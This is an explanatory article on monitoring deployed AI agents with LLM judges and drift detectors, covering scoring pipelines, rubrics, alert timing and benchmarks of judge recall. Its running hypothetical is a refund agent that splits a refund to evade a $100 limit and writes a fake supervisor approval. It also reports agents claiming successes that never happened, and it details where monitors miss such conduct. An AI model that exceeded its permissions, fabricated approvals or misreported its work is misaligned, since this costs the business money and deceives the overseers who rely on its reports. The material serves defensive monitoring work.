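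The study used datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, so the data gave no obvious warning. On one dataset, a neural network forecast accurately for a year and then got rapidly worse, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Someone watching the inputs could not have known which of the two was about to fail. Some models also coped well with data that drifted a great deal. Slow concept drift may still explain much of the models' decline, since the choice of datasets ruled out only sudden changes.

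This is discouraging for early warning, because an abrupt decline, unlike a gradual one, may leave no time to act. A year of good results did not rule out an abrupt decline.

In a third pattern, a model's typical error stayed low while its errors became more variable. An average quality score could hide this kind of change. Suppose a judge grades an agent's sessions from 1 to 5. If 95% of the sessions improve from 4.4 to 4.5 and the other 5% drop from 4 to 2, the average stays at about 4.4. A chart of the share of sessions graded 2 or lower would show the drop immediately.

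### Alerts that engineers ignore

Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers who often put an alert on every input and output of a model. Many of these alerts went off while the model was performing well. "You typically ignore most alerts," said one engineer, who estimated that about 90% needed no immediate action. The same engineer remembered only one time in years when an alert was serious enough to get people out of bed. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first two turns on call, so the team has them shadow someone until they recognize the usual patterns.

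Some teams silenced alerts and so risked missing real drops in performance. Experienced engineers preferred to keep the alerts and filter them by eye. One company was building a model to filter them automatically, based on how often engineers had acted on each type. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, quotes an engineer's example of an alert that had appeared 1,000 times and people ignored 45% of the time. The interviews are good evidence that alert fatigue is common, but they do not measure how many failures it caused teams to miss.

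Badly chosen thresholds are part of the cause, and one engineer said that nobody knew how to set them. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used census data on income to simulate 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, a detector popular in industry, sorts values into ten bins and compares the number in each bin with the number expected. At its standard setting, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. With 50 cases, each bin has only about five, so chance alone makes the counts look different from those expected.

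Another detector in Singh's test gave almost no false alarms, but it also missed nearly all of the real drift that Singh introduced later. The most useful of the five detectors, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave less than one false alarm in 30 days and detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of the days. Singh used a single dataset and changed only people's ages, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the effect of batch size should. Batch size also matters for judges. For example, a shop that scores 200 sessions a day and splits them among ten product categories has only about 20 scores in each.

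*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, describes the same fatigue and adds that an alert is of little use if engineers can't work out what changed, how serious it is or what to do. Judges have an advantage here because they can identify a session and give a written reason for its low grade, which an engineer can check in a few minutes. A drift alarm may report only that the distribution of order values has shifted.

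### Combining a judge with a few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach for companies that have few true labels but can get many uncertain ones from a second model. In its simplest form, with a judge as the second model and people supplying the true labels, the estimate is:

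estimated failure rate = J(unchecked) + [H(checked) − J(checked)]

J is the share of sessions that the judge fails, and H is the share that people fail. "Checked" sessions are a random sample that both have graded. Suppose the shop's judge fails 12% of the 1,500 sessions that only it has graded. In the 100 checked sessions, people fail 9 and the judge fails 14. The judge is too strict by five points, so the estimate is 12 + (9 − 14) = 7%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, however bad the judge is. But a poor judge makes the estimate noisier, so it takes longer to gather enough evidence to justify an alarm.

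One test of the method used a small language model that answered benchmark questions, which were harder from step 200 onward. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 questions that a second, usually stronger model also answered. For those 15, a mismatch between the two models' answers counted as an error. The monitors tracked the average error since the first step, which crossed the tolerated level at step 280.

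| Monitor | Average step at which the alarm went off |
|---|---|
| True labels only | about 530 |
| True labels plus the weakest second model | 509 |
| True labels plus the strongest second model, GPT-4.1 | 450 |

Both methods had the same limit on false alarms, so the comparison is fairer than most. The second model brought the alarm forward by up to 80 steps, and better models generally gave earlier alarms. The gain is useful but modest, because even the best version raised the alarm 170 steps after the average error had crossed the threshold. In a similar test with images, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the trial. The benchmark questions also had definite answers, which made the second model's task easier than grading a refund conversation.

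### What carries over to judges

A judge has information that a drift test lacks, because it reads the agent's work and can compare it with a policy. Garg and colleagues' proof applies to methods that have no information about how the right answers have changed. If the shop adds the new 30-day return window to the rubric, the judge can fail a day-45 refund in the first session it reads, even though the customers' messages look the same as before. The judge instead relies on the assumption that its rubric and its understanding of the case are correct. If the rubric still has the 60-day window, the judge will pass every late refund and the average score will not move.

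A judge is still a substitute for the true outcome, so a company has to check it against outcomes, and one check may not be enough. Garg and colleagues tried to improve an older confidence-based method by fitting it to labeled examples of some changes, then used it on others. On images of living things, this reduced the average error on unfamiliar subtypes from 24 points to 13, which was still large. Similarly, a judge that reliably detects vague replies may be poor at detecting split refunds, and only a test with split refunds would reveal this.

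Such checks are rare. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. The evidence for generative AI came mostly from industry publications and vendors' claims. Naveed and colleagues list validating substitutes among six priorities for future work.

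Language models also weaken one of the older field's basic assumptions, that growing distance from the training data is a good reason to expect failure. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that a traditional medical model learns one task from one population, so people expect it to get worse as the population changes. A general language model never learned the hospital's task from the hospital's patients, and most of its clinical work probably differs from its training data anyway. Changes to prompts, outdated knowledge and the way staff use the model may matter more.

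One proposal is to monitor each capability, such as summarizing or translating, across all the tasks that use it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task occasionally leaves out information, too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the errors reveals that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The proposal includes no experiment to test it. Pooling can also hide problems. If three tasks of equal size share a fault, pooling their scores makes it about 1.7 times as prominent against random variation, but if only one task has the fault, pooling reduces its prominence by the same factor. Anthropic's routing bug was of the second type, so a team would need to examine both pooled and separate scores.

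The older research has least to offer on misbehavior, because nearly all the failures it studied were quality failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that an input could change in ways their tests would miss, but they thought this very unlikely unless somebody caused it deliberately, and they did not offer the tests as a defense against that. A classifier that mislabels a scan doesn't write a note to justify the mistake, whereas an agent that splits a refund and invents a supervisor's approval produces part of the evidence that the judge will read. A company could find that its judge agrees with human graders on thousands of honest mistakes and still not know how often it would treat an invented approval as real.

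## How live scoring works, from trace to alert

Whether a judge flags an invented approval depends partly on the input it gets from the scoring system. If the trace leaves out the refund amounts, the judge can't add them up. A session passes through nine stages between the agent's work and a person's attention.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Messages, tool calls, tool results | A trace |
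| Redact | The trace | The same trace with private details replaced |
| Select | All recent traces | The traces to score |
| Build the prompt | One trace, the rubric, the policy, the list of tools | One text for the judge |
| Grade | That text | A grade and a reason in a fixed format |
| Store | The grade and reason | An entry linked to the trace |
| Average | Grades from a set period | A pass rate or mean score |
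| Compare | The average and a threshold | An alert, or nothing |
| Review | An alert or a single bad grade | A person's decision |

Several companies sell such systems. Their documentation is good evidence of what the products do, but it doesn't show how many failures they catch.

### Recording the session and removing private data

Google Cloud's monitors need the messages sent to the model, its replies, its standing instructions and its tool definitions. Message recording is also opt-in, and developers who use Google's toolkit turn it on with two settings. If no scores appear, the first troubleshooting step is to check whether the traces contain these fields.

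A recorder can also lose individual events. If it lost two of the three $80 refunds for the espresso machine, the trace would show only one refund, which is permitted. ADK's *BigQuery Agent Analytics*, which documents a logging plugin for that toolkit, describes counters for events that the plugin dropped or could not format. A company that exports these counters to its own monitoring at least knows that some traces have gaps.

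Grafana's *Configure evaluators and evaluation rules*, part of the manual for its monitoring product, warns that the judge's provider receives the content being scored. A company may therefore want to use a filter to replace names, addresses and card numbers before sending it. If the filter replaces every order number with the same word, the judge can't check whether the agent refunded the right order. Numbered placeholders, such as "order 1" and "order 2", keep that information. The filter also has to leave amounts, dates and approval records alone, because the judge's scoring depends on them.

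### Which sessions, and how much of each

Most products let a team filter the traffic and then score a sample of the matching sessions, at a rate that depends on cost and on how rare the failures are. Google Cloud offers filters on duration and token use, but a filter for long or expensive sessions would skip the split refund, because that session is neither long nor expensive. Grafana can select conversations in which the agent used a particular tool, so the shop could score every session with a refund call. That filter could still miss false successes of the kind Advani counted. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from the software company Salesforce, gives an example in which the agent never calls the refund tool, so the filter would not select the session.

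The team also has to decide how much of a session the judge grades at once. Grafana can run a judge after every model call, after each reply to the user, or once a conversation has been idle for a set time. Suppose the espresso customer writes three times, and the agent refunds $80 after each message. A judge that reads one turn at a time (a customer's message, the agent's steps and its reply) finds a permitted refund every time, while one that reads the whole session can find all $240. Grading by turn is faster and identifies the exchange that went wrong, so it suits checks on correctness, but limits on the whole session require grading the whole session. If the agent spreads the refunds over three sessions, even a session-level judge misses the total, and the shop needs ordinary code to add up the refunds on the customer's account.

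Grafana's transcripts hold up to 32,000 bytes, roughly 5,000 English words, so long sessions may not fit. The software shortens them by cutting the middle of long messages, starting with the agent's earlier messages, and then drops whole messages if necessary. It always keeps the latest exchange and marks each cut. In a long refund conversation, the judge might read a polite ending but not the eligibility check that the refund depended on.

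### What the judge gets to read

By default, a new Grafana judge for turns or whole conversations gets a compact transcript, which lists tool calls without their inputs or results. For the espresso session, the transcript would show three refund calls but no amounts, so the judge could not distinguish three refunds of $80 from three of $10. Checking those amounts matters most for this agent, and it requires a detailed transcript, which includes inputs and results but is slower and costs more.

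Missing context can also cause false alarms. In a test described in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026), a Google judge marked an agent's legitimate tool calls as "tools not permitted" because it didn't have the list of the agent's tools.

Some evidence lies outside the conversation. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes a ready-made task-success grade that relies on observable outcomes and on confirmations in the agent's replies. Banerjee's agent confirmed a refund that never happened, and a judge that relied on that confirmation would pass the session. Banerjee recommends checking the billing system instead. In live use, a few lines of code could attach the payment system's refund records to each trace before the judge reads it.

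Products differ in whether they show the judge the agent's reasoning. Grafana replaces it with a marker in its transcripts, though a team can add the reasoning from a single model call separately. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews both reasoning and actions. Reasoning can help explain a violation. In the espresso session, it might contain a plan to stay under the limit, or a sincere belief that the limit applies to each payment, and the shop would respond differently to each. But reasoning can also include a confident justification that sways the judge, and some model providers don't supply it. A team can get most of the benefit by having the judge grade the actions alone and adding the reasoning only when sorting the flagged sessions, so that a persuasive justification can't change the first grade.

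### A rubric for the refund agent

Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent grades, and says two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test task. "Did the agent handle the refund appropriately?" would not meet that standard. The shop's rubric could have four narrower items instead.

| Item | Question for the judge | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Did the agent refund the right item, for the right amount, under the current returns policy? | It refunds the $12 filters instead of the $64 grinder |
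| State tracking | Do the agent's actions and final message match the customer's latest request and the latest tool results? | The customer switches to store credit, but the reply still promises a card refund |
| Permissions | Did refunds total $100 or less, or does the approval system show that a human approved more? | It makes three refunds of $80 with no approval on record |
| Honesty | Does a tool result or system record support everything the agent says it did, checked or had approved, including in its notes? | Its notes mention a supervisor's approval that the approval system doesn't contain |

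For each item, the judge answers "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell" and gives a one-sentence reason that identifies the step. "Cannot tell" keeps the judge from having to guess when the transcript is missing evidence. The permissions item refers to the approval system because the agent writes its own case notes, and a false note could otherwise count as approval.

State-tracking failures are easy to overlook because an agent can record a change correctly and still give the user outdated details. Melnyk and Dai tested a travel-planning agent on 25 simulated conversations built around travelers who changed their plans partway through. Using a rubric written for this one behavior, they found that the agent ignored 21% of the changes. In three of the four failures, it had stored the new dates or other details correctly, but its final message repeated the old ones. After the developers added three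 sentences to the agent's instructions, the rate fell to 5%, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only four failures initially.

The same test supports using narrow items rather than one broad grade. In one conversation, the traveler asked for dorm rooms at a particular hostel and the agent repeated its earlier hotel results. The judge's explanation identified this failure, but its general task-success grade was still 0.80 because the agent met four of the five criteria. Google's general judges also write new criteria for each case, and these vary from run to run, so a change in the average grade is hard to interpret. Melnyk and Dai still use these judges to track overall health, and the judges can catch problems that no separate item covers.

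How the shop combines its four items matters just as much, because an average hides which ones failed. If the espresso machine was eligible for a refund, that session passes correctness and state tracking and fails the other two. Its average is 0.5, the same as for a session with the wrong amount and an outdated reply. CRMAgentBench, the benchmark that Banerjee describes, counts a task as failed if any check fails, including checks for forbidden tools and changes to records outside the task. That rule is strict enough for misbehavior, but it also fails a session for any small slip. The shop would do better to chart each item separately. According to *Set up production monitoring* by Databricks, which sells data software, each monitored project can have up to 20 scorers (judges or code checks), so four is well within the limit.

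Each item could also be scored on a numeric scale. Grafana's default is 1 to 10, with 7 as the pass mark. A scale is useful for clarity or tone because it can reveal a slow decline from 9 to 8 that a pass/fail question would miss. It makes little sense for permissions, where a score of 6 has no clear meaning.

Schäfer (2026), in *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps*, argues for yes/no checks that each cover one event and lead to a specific action by a specific person. The article comes from Langfuse, which sells trace-recording software. The article's four example checks flag customers who curse, disagree with the agent, ask for something outside its job or want a fuller answer. Schäfer concedes that the cursing check misses most frustrated customers. None of the four would flag the delighted espresso customer.

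### From a grade to an alert

The judge must return its grade in a form that software can read. Schäfer's prompts, for example, require a true or false score and a one-sentence comment. A session gets no grade if the judge runs out of space before it finishes, uses the wrong format or exceeds its time limit, which in Grafana is 120 seconds per attempt by default.

Missing data can cause a false alarm or hide a real failure, depending on how the software treats it. An example scorer from Databricks gives an empty reply a score of zero. If a recording fault erased the replies, the chart would show a false collapse in quality. *How to monitor the quality of your agent on production traffic*, Databricks' manual for an older product, includes an alert query that leaves ungraded sessions out of the average, so the pass rate could stay at 95% while the number of graded sessions fell almost to zero.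 Showing the number of graded sessions next to the average would expose both problems.

That number would also show when a customer's scoring budget had run out. Grafana stops all judge scoring once a customer reaches its monthly allowance, though code checks keep running. Judge scoring resumes the next month, or sooner if the customer obtains a higher limit. If the judge runs after every model call, one agent stuck in a loop could use up the allowance and leave other sessions unscored. A team can also run a cheap code check first and have the judge read only the sessions that pass. The team then has to send the failed sessions to someone for review, because the judge never grades them.

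Storing grades can also cause problems. Databricks can split a session into several traces, and it attaches a judge's grade for the whole session to the first one, so an engineer who opens the trace with the bad refund may find no grade there. Grafana warns that one of its updates changed the text that some judges receive, so their earlier scores are not directly comparable with later ones. Each stored grade should therefore include the versions of the rubric, judge model and transcript format. Google argues that if a company uses the same metrics before and after launch, a drop in production points to the agent and not to the measurement, but this holds only if all three stay the same.

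The averaging window determines how fast an alarm can react. The older Databricks manual has an example alert for a pass rate below 80%. It describes the query as covering the past hour, but the code covers a day. If the true pass rate suddenly drops from 90% to 60% with steady traffic, an average over the past hour falls below 80% after 20 minutes, while an average over the past day takes eight hours.

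The short window can cause frequent false alarms. If the shop scores 10% of its 2,000 daily sessions, it gets about eight grades an hour, and two failures would set off the alarm. At a healthy pass rate of 90%, chance alone would set it off in almost one hour out of five.

### Sending a case to a person

A single session can be flagged without averaging scores. Grafana can add flagged sessions to a collection for human review, but its rule for failures adds a session only when every evaluator (Grafana's name for a judge or code check) fails it. If the shop set up its four rubric items as separate evaluators, the espresso session would fail two and pass two, so the rule would not add it. The team would have to use a rule that responds to a single evaluator's result instead.

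OpenAI's misalignment monitor checks how agents running on certain OpenAI models interpret their instructions, in cases such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop a conversation automatically. OpenAI says a flag means the agent's actions need review but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to compare the findings with what they wanted the agent to do, check its recent actions, and leave the task stopped if they can't decide.

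The reviewer may have little information. The alert contains only an identifier, which the company's software uses to retrieve the details. The reason for the alert can be blank, including for customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data. OpenAI advises companies to keep the records they need, so the quality of the review depends on the company's own traces.

Coverage also depends on how a company's software connects to the model. OpenAI monitors requests through its Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the software preserves context in certain ways. Otherwise it can only send alerts. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to its Chat Completions API. A company whose agent uses Chat Completions could set up alerts, never receive one, and wrongly conclude that its agent was behaving well.

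### Searching for patterns nobody listed

All of these alerts depend on someone first choosing what to grade. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a variant that looks for the problems itself. AQuA analyzes recorded production sessions, verifies recurring failure patterns, and looks for their causes in a copy of the source code that was running at the time, so its output is closer to a bug report than to a quality score.

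In a replay of 32 sessions, the agent bypassed seat selection in 15 and left out dietary preferences in seven. After developers changed the prompts, those numbers fell to two and zero. This suggests the changes helped, but the replay doesn't show how many failures AQuA missed or how early it found the others. Both failures were also very common. A problem that affects 1% of sessions has a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample of 32, so finding rare misbehavior would require searching far more traffic.

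### From the refund to a person's attention

Suppose the shop's judge grades whole sessions, and the shop treats a conversation as finished after 15 minutes of silence. On Google Cloud's ten-minute schedule, a finished session then waits an average of five minutes for the next run. Azure Databricks' *Production monitoring API reference (legacy)* gives a 15-minute interval for an older service. The table uses the ten-minute interval and Grafana's time limit for the judge, and the other figures are assumed.

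| Step after the refund | Typical wait (minutes) | Slow case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation counts as finished | 15 | 15 |
| The next scoring run starts | 5 | 10 |
| The judge grades the session | 1 | 2 |
| The flag reaches the review queue | 1 | 5 |
| A person opens the case | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 52 | 152 |

The agent issues 20 unauthorized refunds a day, each for $240, or about one every 72 minutes. The expected loss is about $410 in the typical case and $750 in the slow one if the shop scores every session, the judge catches the first bad one, and the reviewer immediately withdraws the agent's refund permission. If the shop waits for the accounts department instead, it loses $144,000.

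The first $240 is gone in both cases because the flag typically takes 22 minutes to arrive. Faster software would not prevent this, because a judge that scores completed work starts after the payment. According to OpenAI's manual, its monitor may identify a concern only after an action is complete, and stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. A report that the system has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

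Only a check before the payment, like Andon Labs' review of outgoing email, could prevent the first loss. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, and IT Brief UK reported that the system reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. Shorter delays could eventually allow checks before actions. At the shop, a judge that approved each refund in advance would make every customer wait, and its false alarms would block legitimate refunds. A check on the running total of refunds could block the second $80 payment almost instantly, but not the first.

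The shop could also wait an hour before sending each refund. Even in the slow case, the judge's flag would arrive after 32 minutes, in time for software to cancel the payment without waiting for a person. This works for refunds because customers are used to waiting for them. It would work for emails or file deletions only if the shop could delay or reverse those too.

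## How many agent failures a judge catches

A judge's flag can cancel a pending refund only if the judge recognizes the bad session. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five* that researchers usually report how often a judge agrees with human raters, but seldom what share of the real problems it finds. The two numbers can be very different.

### Why agreement can hide missed failures

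Suppose human reviewers read 1,000 of the shop's sessions and find 20 failures. The table compares three hypothetical judges on the same sessions. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which is the share of sound sessions that the judge passes (1 minus the false-positive rate).

| Judge | Failures caught (of 20) | Sound sessions flagged (of 980) | Agreement with humans | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
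|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Lenient | 4 | 10 | 97.4% | 20% | 59.5% |
| Strict | 18 | 49 | 94.9% | 90% | 92.5% |

The judge that passes every session has the highest agreement but catches no failures. Sound sessions outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so agreement mostly measures how often a judge passes sound sessions.

A common alternative is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two graders for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything scores 0, the lenient judge 0.22, and the strict judge only 0.40. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that kappa can fall toward zero when failures are rare, even if a judge identifies them well, and recommends balanced accuracy for choosing a judge.

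*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based check on whether agents' answers had support in their traces. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09, meaning that they agreed little more often than chance would predict. The judge approved 6.4% of the answers and the check approved 20.9%, which implies that both approved the same answer in only about 2.5% of traces and that nearly all of their agreement was on rejections.

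### A judge on an ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei work at Lumivate, whose agent takes food and drink orders for restaurant and café brands in Southeast Asia. They studied the version for a Singapore coffee brand, which serves customers in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. A test program generated the conversations from 34 types of scenario, such as large group orders and cancellations. Most conversations had five to nine customer messages.

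The built-in judge graded each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate produced the overall pass or fail that the company acted on. Reviewers read the full conversations and tool calls to find what the system missed. They counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

| Batch | What the review confirmed | What the automated system caught |
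|---|---|---|
| First | 9 patterns | 2 patterns (22%) |
| Second (100 conversations) | 23 distinct defects and 7 more patterns | No defects; the gate passed all 100 conversations |
| Third (after fixes) | 85 issues and 14 more patterns | No count given, but defects again got past the gate |

The third review was the most careful. Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a verifier assigned to refute them confirmed 85 and rejected 22 outright. Many of the 85 were serious and involved money, the contents of the cart or broken safeguards. Several patterns were old defects that had returned after a fix.

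Because the counts are small, two out of nine is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 6% to 55%, and zero out of 23 with a true recall of up to 14%. The two results may also describe different parts of the system. Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch was part of the second, in which the gate passed everything, so the gate can't have caught the two patterns. Those detections probably came from a separate log of low grades on the three items.

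### Noticing, classifying and acting

Zhang and colleagues also examined the judge's notes on 220 conversations that the gate had passed. The judge had written a bug note on 125 of them. Such a system can miss a failure because the judge does not notice it, the rubric has no category for it, or the software does not act on the grade.

The evidence is clearest for the last two. The rubric had no category for cart tracking, safeguards such as asking for confirmation, recovery from problems, or safety. Half of the 30 patterns the reviews had confirmed by then were of these types. Of the 125 notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice, where an engineer would expect to find complaints about tone.

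The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. The grades had no effect. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate recorded 121 failures, all of them missing responses. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

How well the judge noticed defects is less certain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it often noticed them and that the rest of the system discarded what it found. But nobody checked whether the judge's 125 notes were correct. Two annotators who couldn't see the judge's output reviewed a sample of 80 conversations. One marked defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the sample was typical, most of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on them would have failed many good conversations.

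Some defects are also hard to notice from a single message. In one scenario, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. To check the result, a judge has to go back three messages to find out which order the customer means. In another, a customer mentions a dairy allergy while confirming a cart. Grading the last reply for tone doesn't involve checking the cart for milk. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested new rubric categories, but they expect that these would help the judge classify such defects correctly without helping it find many more of them.

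Each of the three problems therefore needs its own fix. The online shop's rubric already has a category for split refunds, but the shop would still need an alert for that category and a judge that reads the whole session.

The developer's own employees wrote the study, which covers one agent, one judge and one rubric. Only one analyst reviewed the second batch. The test program favored scenarios in which defects spread over several messages. The system was worst at catching these, so it would probably catch a larger share of defects with real customers. However, the two annotators each missed defects that the other found, so the reviews may have undercounted the failures.

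### Benchmarks of judges on agent traces

Benchmarks test the judge alone, without a gate that might ignore its verdict. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and then tested 12 judges. Even for the best judge, about 30% of the runs it passed had failed. The judges also had to flag runs in which the agent took unnecessary actions that might cause side effects, such as buying extra products. Such actions are closer to misbehavior than failing a task is. In one setup, GPT-4o mini caught 71% of those runs, but only 7% of its flags were correct.

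Newer models do better. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, recorded people completing long computer tasks, typically of about 120 steps. They wrote the tasks in similar pairs and created failures by swapping the instructions between the two tasks in a pair, so a recording might show flawless work on a slightly different request. The table shows results for the harder part of the benchmark. A judge "with tools" could search the recording and choose which screenshots to open, while a "direct" judge received a fixed version of the whole recording at once.

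| Judge | Failures caught | Sound runs wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 90% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 62% | 6% |

(Unreadable verdicts count as errors, which may inflate the right-hand column.)

GPT-5.5 with tools has the best balanced accuracy, 81%, but it may not be the best choice for a shop. If 5% of sessions were faulty and these rates held, about 14% of the sessions it flagged for review would be real failures, compared with 34% for the direct Qwen judge. However, Qwen would miss far more failures. On the easier part of the benchmark, both judges had a balanced accuracy above 92%. The harder part excludes every case on which three other models together gave more than 18 correct verdicts out of 24,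 and its failures are mismatched instructions, not mistakes that agents made.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. In cases that nearly all methods got wrong, judges built on GPT-5-mini had usually rejected good work, while those built on Qwen2.5-VL had nearly always accepted failures. The Qwen judges typically overlooked a condition in the request, such as the "nearest" parking lot, or accepted work that was only partly complete.

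A team can adjust this strictness by combining verdicts. With GPT-5-mini, Wang and colleagues passed a run if at least three of the six methods approved it. Their figures imply that this rule caught about 88% of failures and wrongly failed 7% of good runs, and that requiring five approvals caught about 96% of failures but wrongly failed 33% of good runs.

A judge can flag a real error but explain it wrongly. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had data scientists check 1,131 errors that judges had flagged in customer-service and coding runs. They fully endorsed 49% of the flags. In another 26%, the judge had found the right step but explained the error badly, and the remaining 25% should not have been flagged. The strongest judge located the error correctly in 88% of cases and gave the right reason in 65%. More reasoning effort improved the results, and OpenAI has also found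 that stronger judges detect more. The data scientists reviewed only flagged runs, so the dataset cannot show how many errors the judges missed.

A judge's measured recall can overstate its ability to detect faults. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in simulated refund sessions, four of which left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and that reply could not detect those four, yet its recall on them ranged from 34% to 76%. It flagged the original, faultless sessions exactly as often. A company that tests a judge with planted faults should therefore also run it on the clean version of each session and subtract that flag rate from the recall. By that measure, the version of the judge that checked every step detected all the faults of these four types, but only 18% of the invented promises that Mohammadi had added to replies.

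### Evidence outside the transcript

A trace may not contain the evidence a judge needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, points out that files, database records and web pages can contradict a transcript that looks complete. The clearest case is a false success, such as when an agent reports a refund that was never issued.

Advani tested whether five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from true ones. The score measures how often a judge rates a false success as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No setup scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the complete task specification didn't help, and neither did showing them only the customer's requests and the tool results. When limited to flagging 10% of sessions, the best judge found only 13% of the false successes.

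The judges were responding to confident language. When shown a false claim of success and an honest admission of failure, they rated the admission as the worse failure at least 70% of the time. At the shop, such a judge might flag an agent that admits it can't issue a refund and pass one that falsely claims to have issued one.

Live access to the system the agent worked on helps more. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final state of each environment and let judges inspect it with tools. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains were smallest, at 2 and 6 points, on database tasks, which are the most like checking a refund. Allowing more tool calls improved the scores, but more reasoning effort did not reliably do so.

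If the correct end state is known, ordinary code is more accurate than a judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a judge agreed on 95. The judge tended to miss errors that looked tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its models turn an agent's claims into checks, run them and keep the evidence. On 445 coding traces, it beat the strongest plain judge tested.

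### Biases

A team that runs its judge twice and gets the same grades has learned only that the judge is consistent, not that the grades are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always chose the first of two answers would give perfectly repeatable results. This tendency to favor the first answer, called position bias, hardly matters for scoring single sessions, and neither do some other well-known biases of judge models, but the wider problem still applies.

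Other biases are specific to traces. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three: preferring a longer run even if the extra steps add nothing, overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and overlooking a wrong input to a real tool. A judge with the third bias would miss the refund of the $12 filters, because the agent called the right tool with the wrong item.

The evidence on whether judges favor their own model family is mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared four judges on simulated complaints, and each was most generous, relative to the other judges, to agents from its own family. The effect was weakest for GPT-5. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar results, and notes that researchers have to separate favoritism from cases where a family's answers really are better. But Pisupati and colleagues found no significant bias, and in tests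 by Wang and colleagues, the Qwen judge was less likely to pass failed runs by its own family.

The type of grading may explain the difference. In the complaint study, judges scored how fairly the agent had treated the customer, which is partly subjective, while in the other two they decided whether a run or step contained an error. A shop has more reason to use a judge from another model family when scoring tone than when checking refund totals. A different family might also help if related models misread a policy in the same way, for example by applying the $100 limit to each payment.

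### Estimating the true failure rate

If a company knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate how many failures there really are. The method comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges. Flagged sessions are either real failures that the judge caught or sound sessions that it wrongly flagged:

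flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

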